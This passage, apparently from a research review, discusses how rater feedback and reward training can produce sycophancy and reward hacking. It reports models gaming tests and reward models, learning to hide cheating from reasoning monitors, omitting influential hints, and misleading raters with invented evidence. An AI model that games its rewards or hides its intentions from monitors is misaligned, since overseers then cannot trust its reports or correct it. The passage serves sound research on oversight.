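Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is often largest where agreement is appropriate, and that this weakens the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their results for factual claims support this conclusion. Their results for moral claims support it less, because Chatbot Arena's largest gap is for claims that the grader considered invalid. That figure may be imprecise, since the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category with barely more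 than 100 would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Who is judging, and what training does with the result

A user whose own conduct is in question has a stake that a paid rater lacks. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and HH-RLHF's workers had to choose as if they had written the request. Both groups favoured agreement more than Community Alignment's annotators did, but this comparison is only suggestive because Community Alignment also covers different topics and shows annotators four replies at a time. However, Cheng's participants showed the same 9% difference for an imagined dispute as for a real one, so taking the user's role may be enough to make people favour agreement. If so, asking raters to judge as outsiders could help.

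Even a small preference for agreement can affect the trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if the original model's agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than its other replies.

Suppose two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeing one 59% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, the agreeing reply then scores ln(0.59 ÷ 0.41) = 0.36 higher. A standard form of training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.36β), where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward. A model that initially agreed half the time would agree 59% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 10.

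Real replies differ in many ways at once, and raters reward truth as well as agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they used the reward model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistakes less often.

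Written criteria can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated judges whose rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness, which one rubric defined partly as validating the user's views. Its rate of inappropriate agreement exceeded that of versions trained on the opposite values by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Telling human raters to reward supportive replies could have the same effect.

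### When the opinion is the rater's own

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes sycophancy as a reply's agreement with a belief the user expressed in the prompt. That definition does not cover a rater who opposes the death penalty and grades an essay that argues against it, since the essay contains no flattery and its prompt may have been neutral. A developer can tell raters to ignore praise, which is easy to see, but raters may not notice that an argument seems sound to them because they already agree with its conclusion. This is close to belief bias, except that there is no answer key to show whether the argument is sound.

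*The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024) cites research by Taber and Lodge in which people judged arguments to be stronger when they matched their attitudes. Testing this directly requires people with opposing views to grade the same material, and the few available results are mixed.

In *The Moral Debater* (2022), six liberals and conservatives ranked arguments by effectiveness. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.29 overall, 0.35 among liberals and 0.51 among conservatives. This looks like a political divide, but W tends to be higher in smaller groups even if people rank at random. The average correlation r between pairs of raters corrects for this:

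r = (mW − 1) ÷ (m − 1),

where m is the number of raters. If each camp had three members, r was 0.15 overall, 0.03 among liberals and 0.27 among conservatives. The liberals then agreed with one another less than the mixed group did, and six people are too few to settle the question anyway.

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) used more raters and compared the average ratings that liberals and conservatives gave the same news items. When raters did no research, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.90 on non-political items but only 0.69 on political ones. Each liberal average combined 18 people's ratings, so individual errors largely cancelled out, and much of the remaining difference probably came from politics.

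Other studies found less bias. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) reports a slight party bias when people labelled whether a statement agreed with a position. *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019) found little or no effect of readers' politics on their ratings of slanted articles, but the study had not chosen articles on divisive issues. The tasks in all these studies concern persuasion, accuracy and slant, and none had raters with opposing views label the individual steps of an argument.

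Step labels should help somewhat, because a rater who dislikes a conclusion still has to name a faulty step, but an argument can mislead even when every step is correct. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to use a chatbot to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. If someone guessed "increases by two", one version of the chatbot offered 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Only 8.4% of its users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Among users of an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found it. Each confirming example was correct, so a rater who checked them one by one would have passed them all.

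### Mixed panels and mirrored arguments

Telling raters to ignore their opinions is easy but has not been proven to work. Gretz and colleagues gave that instruction, and their raters still agreed little about which arguments were good.

Developers can instead recruit raters with opposing views and give each group equal weight. Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 30% of right-leaning raters approve of argument A, while 70% of each group approve of argument B. In a panel of eight left-leaning and two right-leaning raters, A averages 78% approval and B averages 70%. With equal weights, A's average falls to 60%, below B's 70%.

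Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, works on a similar principle. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), it defines a helpful note as one that raters with different political viewpoints approve of. This rule prevents one camp from outvoting the other, but it does not ensure that the reasoning is valid. Both camps may approve of an argument because it is too bland to offend them, or one may reject a sound argument because it cannot accept the conclusion.

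There is better evidence for giving raters time to do research. When raters in the 2021 misinformation study searched for evidence or reviewed it before judging, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of political items rose from 0.69 to about 0.80. It took about eight lay raters who did no research to match the performance of one journalist, but fewer than four who did. Evidence helps less when the dispute is about values.

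Grading the case for both sides would test the raters themselves. A developer could write pairs of arguments with the same flaw and opposite conclusions:

- One state raised its minimum wage and employment rose the next year, so higher minimum wages create jobs.
- Another state raised its minimum wage and employment fell the next year, so higher minimum wages destroy jobs.

Both arguments infer a cause from a single case. A rater who accepts both is too lenient, and one who accepts only one of them has probably judged by the conclusion. The developer can use this test without knowing how minimum wages affect employment. Raters should see the two arguments far apart, or each argument should go to different members of each camp, so that nobody adjusts a verdict to look consistent. Showing both sides together may work better for arguments that mislead by omission, because the opposing case often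 supplies the evidence that the other left out.

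## What written reasoning can and cannot show a rater

Even a perfectly balanced panel of raters can judge only the model's text, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. How serious this is depends on how well people can infer a model's process from its text, how often models leave out something that influenced them, and what happens to the text when developers reward it. Several developers now avoid rewarding the text because of that last concern.

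### Which sentence changed the next one

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect later steps. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school problems from GSM8K, and split the reasoning into sentences. They picked a target sentence, deleted only one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. They switched off the randomness in the models' output, so any change came from the deletion. Another language model scored the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a change, and 8 or more as no change.

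The researchers repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one just before the target, and turned the results into 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without that sentence.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options were:

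- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The answer is C, although B seems the obvious choice because it contains the number. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". It didn't need B to get the number, because the 60 metres is also in the problem.

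Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered all 50 questions, with bonuses for high scores. They averaged 29.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Having a scientific background, being familiar with AI reasoning, or spending longer on a question didn't help.

Pooling the answers helped little. At least half of the participants chose the same option on 25 questions, and that option was right on 10 of them (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%, so the majority may have done no better than chance.

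Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something in the text drew them to the wrong sentence. Adding more raters would not correct that kind of mistake.

The study has limits that matter for step labels. The models solved all of these easy problems and may not have needed much of what they wrote. On harder problems, later steps probably depend more on earlier results, which could make the dependencies easier to see. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of a sentence's causal influence. If the model could take the 60 metres from either the problem or sentence B, deleting B changes nothing, even if the model had been using B. And a deletion counts as influential if it changes the next sentence, even if the model would have stated the same fact one sentence later and reached the same answer.

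The participants also didn't judge whether a step was correct, which a rater can check without knowing what made the model write it. The result is a bigger problem for labels about progress than for labels about correctness. Under OpenAI's instructions, a rater would label "let me break this down step by step" only "okay" because it adds nothing, yet in this example it changed what the model wrote next. A rater who decides whether a step advances the solution is judging the written argument, and that judgment may be a poor guide to the step's effect on the model.

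### Influences that models leave out

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps. Researchers usually test for such shortcuts by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning.

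In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 such questions to 12 open-weight models, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It averaged 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone's suggested answer. Earlier research that Young cites had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It also found that reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer, so raters who take length for thoroughness could reward concealment.

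These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 responses and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, kappa between two of the methods was as low as 0.06.

A model's written reasoning can mention a hint without disclosing that the model followed it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) therefore counts only reasoning that states an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Such statements appeared more often when the preference was in the user's message than when it was in the output of a tool, such as a search. This makes the influence of a preference harder for raters to detect in agents, which take much of their information from tools.

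Which text the rater reads also matters. Many current models write a long working text, then a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same experiment, found that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of the cases where a model adopted a wrong hint. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the highest acknowledgement rate, the figure was 92.5%. A rater who saw only that model's answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements in its working text.

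Raters can catch a derivation that does not support its answer. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) gave models a complete working text, removed parts of it from the models' memory, and had them write their answers. On competition problems, the best of the memory-saving methods they tested preserved many right answers, but most of those answers came with invalid or incomplete derivations. Two people checked 50 outputs and agreed on 96% of them about whether the reasoning was fully correct (kappa = 0.92).

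Tests that use hints may make models look less open than they are on longer tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. A model is less able to leave out the intermediate results of a long calculation if it needs to write them down to continue. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that reading the reasoning worked far better than watching only a model's actions and final outputs. *Monitoring monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes the reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, as long as an observer can use it to identify what matters about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

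### From rewarding the reasoning to leaving it alone

When OpenAI recommended process supervision in 2023, it expected the method to make reasoning easier to interpret. It also reported a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

Two years later, OpenAI trained an agent to edit code until the code passed a set of tests, and had a second model monitor the agent's reasoning and actions. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that the developer didn't intend. During training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly every task.

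OpenAI's researchers then made the monitor's assessment part of the reward. The agents became more capable and better behaved after a little of this training, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while still cheating at a significant rate. The researchers concluded that developers may have to give up some performance, a loss they call a "monitorability tax", to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

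An invented example shows how the same penalty could have both effects. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and a cheat always passes. The model earns 1 point for a pass and loses 0.8 points for a cheat it discusses in its reasoning.

| Behaviour | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheat, discussed in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
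| Cheat, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the model almost always discusses its cheating in its reasoning at first, the penalty means that its usual cheating receives less reward than honest work. But cheating that it doesn't discuss receives the most reward, and the model can learn to do this once training has produced enough examples.

Google DeepMind also changed its mind about the value of reading models' reasoning. Its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says that when monitoring became a priority for its safety team a couple of years earlier, the prevailing opinion was that models' reasoning was unfaithful. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) calls the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy.

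### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

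If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126:

| Hacks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

Hacking rose by a quarter, but a rater who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by about a tenth, and one who judged by the vocabulary, by more than half.

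In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, although the runs were small and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

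### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported a similar accident in May 2026 but found little harm. In part of the training for several recent models, the language models that graded the outputs were also shown the reasoning. This affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw an early draft, describes OpenAI's evidence. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and OpenAI's measure of how well reasoning can be monitored stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure.

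The reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of episodes anyway, so OpenAI's comparison could not detect a grader that changed its score in 1% of episodes because of the reasoning.

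Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 episodes in every million (the review's own figure is ten times too high). Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, possibly without any change in the monitoring measure. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the accident had suppressed such mentions.

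Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of episodes while training Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence of their intentions. A commenter objected that the affected tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, had checkable results, so the reasoning would not have affected the reward. Another reply said the reward model would quite likely penalize a stated plan to cheat.

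To settle such questions, the post suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. This measures the right thing, because a grader can see the reasoning and still ignore it. In Google's run, the model's discussion of hacking could directly trigger the penalty for hacking, while OpenAI's graders barely responded to the reasoning. Step labels from human raters would be closer to Google's case, since the reward would depend entirely on what the model wrote. A rater who read "I'll guess what the marker wants" would presumably call it a bad step, and the model could improve its label by leaving the sentence out.

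### Explanations and working text

In the early experiments on step labels, such as OpenAI's on mathematical solutions, the same text was both the model's working and the explanation that a person would read. Many models now write the two separately, so developers can grade one without grading the other.

There is a good case for grading the explanation. A published proof usually leaves out failed attempts, and readers judge it by whether it holds, regardless of how the mathematician found it. A rater can judge a model's solution the same way, and OpenAI's 30-second rule suits text written to be checked. Outside mathematics, a rater can learn less from the explanation alone. If a model recommends a treatment because the user seemed to want it, its list of medical reasons can be accurate and still hide why it made the recommendation. Training on raters' approval can also make wrong answers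 more convincing.

A rater is most likely to find a model's real reason for an answer in its written reasoning, but rewarding that reasoning gives the model an incentive to leave the real reason out. Grading it can also locate the first mistake in a long attempt and discourage a bad plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's agents improved under light training against the monitor, but a developer would need to know when to stop, and the reasoning keeps looking better after that point.

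Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will be candid either. Young cites an experiment in which training on outcomes taught models to exploit hints, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated. The model also stopped mentioning it in its ungraded reasoning.

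More capable models may also depend less on written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, can do much more without writing down its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI denies that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused this.

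Developers can still have raters read a model's written reasoning without using their judgments as rewards. Raters could check a sample of episodes for hidden influences or plans to cheat, and the developer could use what they find to fix the task or the test. Some selection pressure would remain, because a developer who keeps changing the training until raters stop finding problems also selects for reasoning whose problems are hard to find.

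## What happens when models are trained on raters' approval

Training on raters' approval also selects for flaws that raters overlook, even when no one intends it to. It makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are right or because raters overrate them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. True correctness is what the developer wants, and establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit. The human verdict is what one rater decides in a few minutes. The proxy is the automatic score that training raises, usually a reward model's. If the proxy rises but correctness does not, people can still reject the bad answers they recognise. It is worse if an answer exploits the proxy and also fools the rater.

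### How one answer in fifty takes over

In a hypothetical example, a model answers the same question many times. It is right 60% of the time and obviously wrong 38% of the time. The other 2% of answers are wrong but so convincing that raters prefer them to the right ones. The reward model has learned this preference, and the developer keeps whichever of N answers it scores highest.

The developer gets a convincing wrong answer whenever the N candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. The developer gets an obviously wrong answer only if all N candidates are obviously wrong, which happens with probability 0.38^N.

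| Candidates (N) | Right | Wrong but convincing | Obviously wrong | Raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0% | 100% |

Choosing among four answers helps a great deal because the reward model rejects those with obvious errors. Choosing among more than four makes the selected answers worse, but raters still approve nearly all of them.

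Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula for this kind of selection. The share of answers with a given fault changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where g is 1 for an answer with the fault and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. With N = 50, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 0.9^49, or 0.006, and one at the 99th gets 0.61. So a fault can be rare, and can even score badly on average, and still spread if it is common among the very highest scores. Their analysis of reinforcement learning has a similar consequence: a few faulty answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect of training as optimisation gets stronger. A developer who sees a fault decline under light training can't assume that it will keep declining.

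Real reward models can do much better than the one in the example. OpenAI's reward model chose from up to 1,860 candidate answers per problem and picked a right one for most of its test problems. So on those problems, convincing errors must have been much rarer than the example's one in fifty, or must have outscored right answers less consistently.

### More approval, no more right answers

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people. In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In their programming task, another model of that size wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

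The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing about 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts.

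Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Raters earned a bonus for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | False positives, before and after |
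|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later answers were more convincing but no more wrong than the earlier ones. Raters judging the model trained on the task-specific reward made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

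Carelessness does not explain this. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading answers in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540). The result also did not come from a few gullible raters, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward.

After training, the reading model contradicted itself less and supported wrong answers with more plausible evidence, some of it invented and some quoted selectively. The programs became harder to read, and the faulty ones more often passed the few tests that a rater wrote.

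The researchers also trained the models on true correctness and had people judge answers to a sample of 160 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before. This suggests that the gap between the proxy and correctness caused the earlier results, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small and are now old, and the raters had little time. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. The programming reward was designed to imitate weak checking. Raters gave one verdict per answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether labeling each step would have protected them.

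### A dispute about the missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since seriously challenged the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the published code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. The language model received only the opening of the passage during training. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Training can teach a model in that position to sound right, but not to answer more accurately. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

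They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than their results support. When they kept the newer model but removed the text, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompting was enough to stop the decline. The full passage clearly explains only the gain in accuracy.

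They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. After the corrected training, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured whether raters would accept more of them. The programming experiment has a milder version of the same flaw. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow.

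Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check long documents either. The paper should have said so. Given the criticism, the reading task is evidence only about the narrower case in which whoever supplies the reward cannot check the answer, not about ordinary, competently run training. In the corrected experiment, where the reward model had the passage to check against, training on a proxy for approval improved the answers considerably.

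A recent experiment without human raters shows how far the first case can go. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The reward didn't depend on truth at all, and no developer would choose such a reward for an assistant. But a rater who can't check an argument and rewards it for being convincing gives nearly the same signal.

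### Whether step rewards hold up better

Step labels ought to leave less room for this, since a rater who has to approve each line can't be carried along by the whole. The best-known attempt to use step rewards in large-scale training ended with the developer giving them up. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

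- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels do not scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up costs computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still considered these models good at choosing among finished answers, and concluded only that their benefit in training was small for the extra computation, though it gives no figures for the comparison. "Inevitably" also seems too strong, since DeepMind trained a model against step scores in 2022 and it got about as many answers right as one trained with an answer-based reward model.

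Later experiments support the worry. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, using only scores from a process reward model. With one such reward model, Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded 3% to 4%.

To find out what had raised the score, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions had scored 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641, but the rephrased solutions scored only 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores given by a larger Skywork model, so a test on ordinary text can miss a weakness that appears after training.

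With a different reward model, from Qwen, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The researchers had scored each solution by its worst step, so adding a step could lower the score but never raise it, and it was safest to make no mathematical claims.

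Human step labels have the same loophole. Under OpenAI's instructions, that sentence would be labeled neutral, which counts as acceptable when the step scores are multiplied. A solution with one empty step scored at 0.99 would therefore beat a solution with ten good steps scored at 0.98 each, because the ten scores multiply to 0.82. The loophole did no damage in OpenAI's experiments because the reward model only chose between finished solutions.

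Averaging the step scores creates the opposite incentive. If sound steps score 1 and faulty ones 0, a solution with one faulty step in four averages 0.75, and adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises the average to 0.95. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding in training, where the number of steps rose along with the reward. Under another scoring rule, solutions shrank to a single step. In a third set-up, the model failed the problem it was given, appended a different problem that was already solved, and received full marks.

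Training models to imitate human raters more closely has not removed the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled people's. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the model was repeating the same critique. The paper's solution was to have the automatic grader check for repetition first. Empty sentences and repeated critiques are easy to notice, and easy to fix once noticed. A plausible but invalid step is harder to notice, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewarding such steps can teach a model to "sound correct while becoming less reliable".

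Tiwari's experiment was also an unusually hard test. The small model could initially solve almost none of the problems, so there were very few sound solutions for training to reinforce, and the reward did not use an answer key.

More successful methods tie the step scores to results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes PRIME, which derives step scores from whether whole attempts succeed, so it needs no step labels. Posterior-GRPO scores the reasoning behind a program but counts that score only if the program works. The score still distinguishes between successful attempts, whereas a reward based only on the outcome would miss errors in their reasoning. Both methods, however, need a way to check the result.

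### Why checkable answers won

DeepSeek rewarded correct mathematics answers and programs that passed their tests, rather than scoring each reasoning step. It gave equal weight to keeping the output in the required format. During training, its first reasoning model improved from solving 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition in a single attempt to solving 77.9%.

Scale is one reason that others followed. That training run had 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as OpenAI's raters labelled for PRM800K. Another is that confident wording doesn't affect whether an answer matches the answer key, so a model can't raise its reward by making a wrong number more persuasive.

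Automatic checking still depends on how good the check is. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment used an automatic outcome reward based on two easy tests, and models learned to pass them with faulty programs. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed all the tests, correctness improved.

Rewarding answers also left DeepSeek's first model with reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly lowered performance. Still, no part of the reward measured whether the reasoning was valid.

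Outside mathematics and code, developers still depend on approval in some form. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks can have several good outcomes, whose quality may depend on context or on consequences that appear much later. Scores from reward models and language-model judges are proxies for that quality. Direct human judgment becomes more expensive as reasoning gets longer, and raters near the limits of their expertise may need a model's help to find errors.

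DeepSeek used a reward model to train its model to be generally helpful. Another language model supplied the preferences, and DeepSeek compared only pairs of responses of similar length to limit length bias. Even so, the original problem returned, and the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

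Stopping training early works if the developer can tell when to stop. DeepSeek could compare the rising reward with contest results that did not depend on anyone's approval. A developer training a model to write legal arguments or policy advice has no such results, and would have to detect a decline in quality by having better-informed people check the work more slowly.

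## Producing reasoning labels at scale

Careful checking by well-informed people is too slow for the scale of modern training. At the pace of *Hard2Verify*'s annotators, checking the 5.3 million solutions in DeepSeek's training run would take 13.5 million hours, a year's work for nearly 7,000 people. Developers have therefore looked for ways to label steps without raters and to make their raters more accurate.

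### Scoring a step by what follows it

The best-known automatic method requires people to supply problems and correct answers, but not to read the reasoning steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model finish the same solution several times from a given step, then scored the step by the fraction of continuations that reached the correct answer.

The score measures how often continuations from a step reach the correct answer, so a false step can still score well. Suppose a solution to the baker's problem begins "6 × 8 = 46", and a model continues it eight times. In five continuations, it redoes the multiplication, gets 48 and reaches the correct answer of 11 bags. In the other three, it subtracts 15 from 46 and ends with a wrong answer. The false step scores 5/8, or 0.63.

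For training, the *Math-Shepherd* team used a simpler label that counts a step as correct if even one continuation succeeds. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, a step passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Here are the results for q = 10%:

| Continuations (K) | Chance that the step passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 16 | 81% |

These figures apply equally to a false step that the model repairs one time in ten and to a sound step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it one time in ten, so the labels don't separate the two cases. Adding continuations increases the number of sound steps labelled correct, but also the number of false ones. *Math-Shepherd* reports the second effect, based on 160 hand-labelled steps from solutions to grade-school problems. With four continuations, 86% of the automatic labels were right, but accuracy fell as more were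 added.

Requiring more continuations to succeed before a step is labelled correct doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team whose reward models were discussed earlier, ran eight continuations per step and found that the higher they set the required share, the worse the resulting reward model became at both choosing answers and finding wrong steps. This is likely because a strict rule labels many sound steps in hard problems as wrong.

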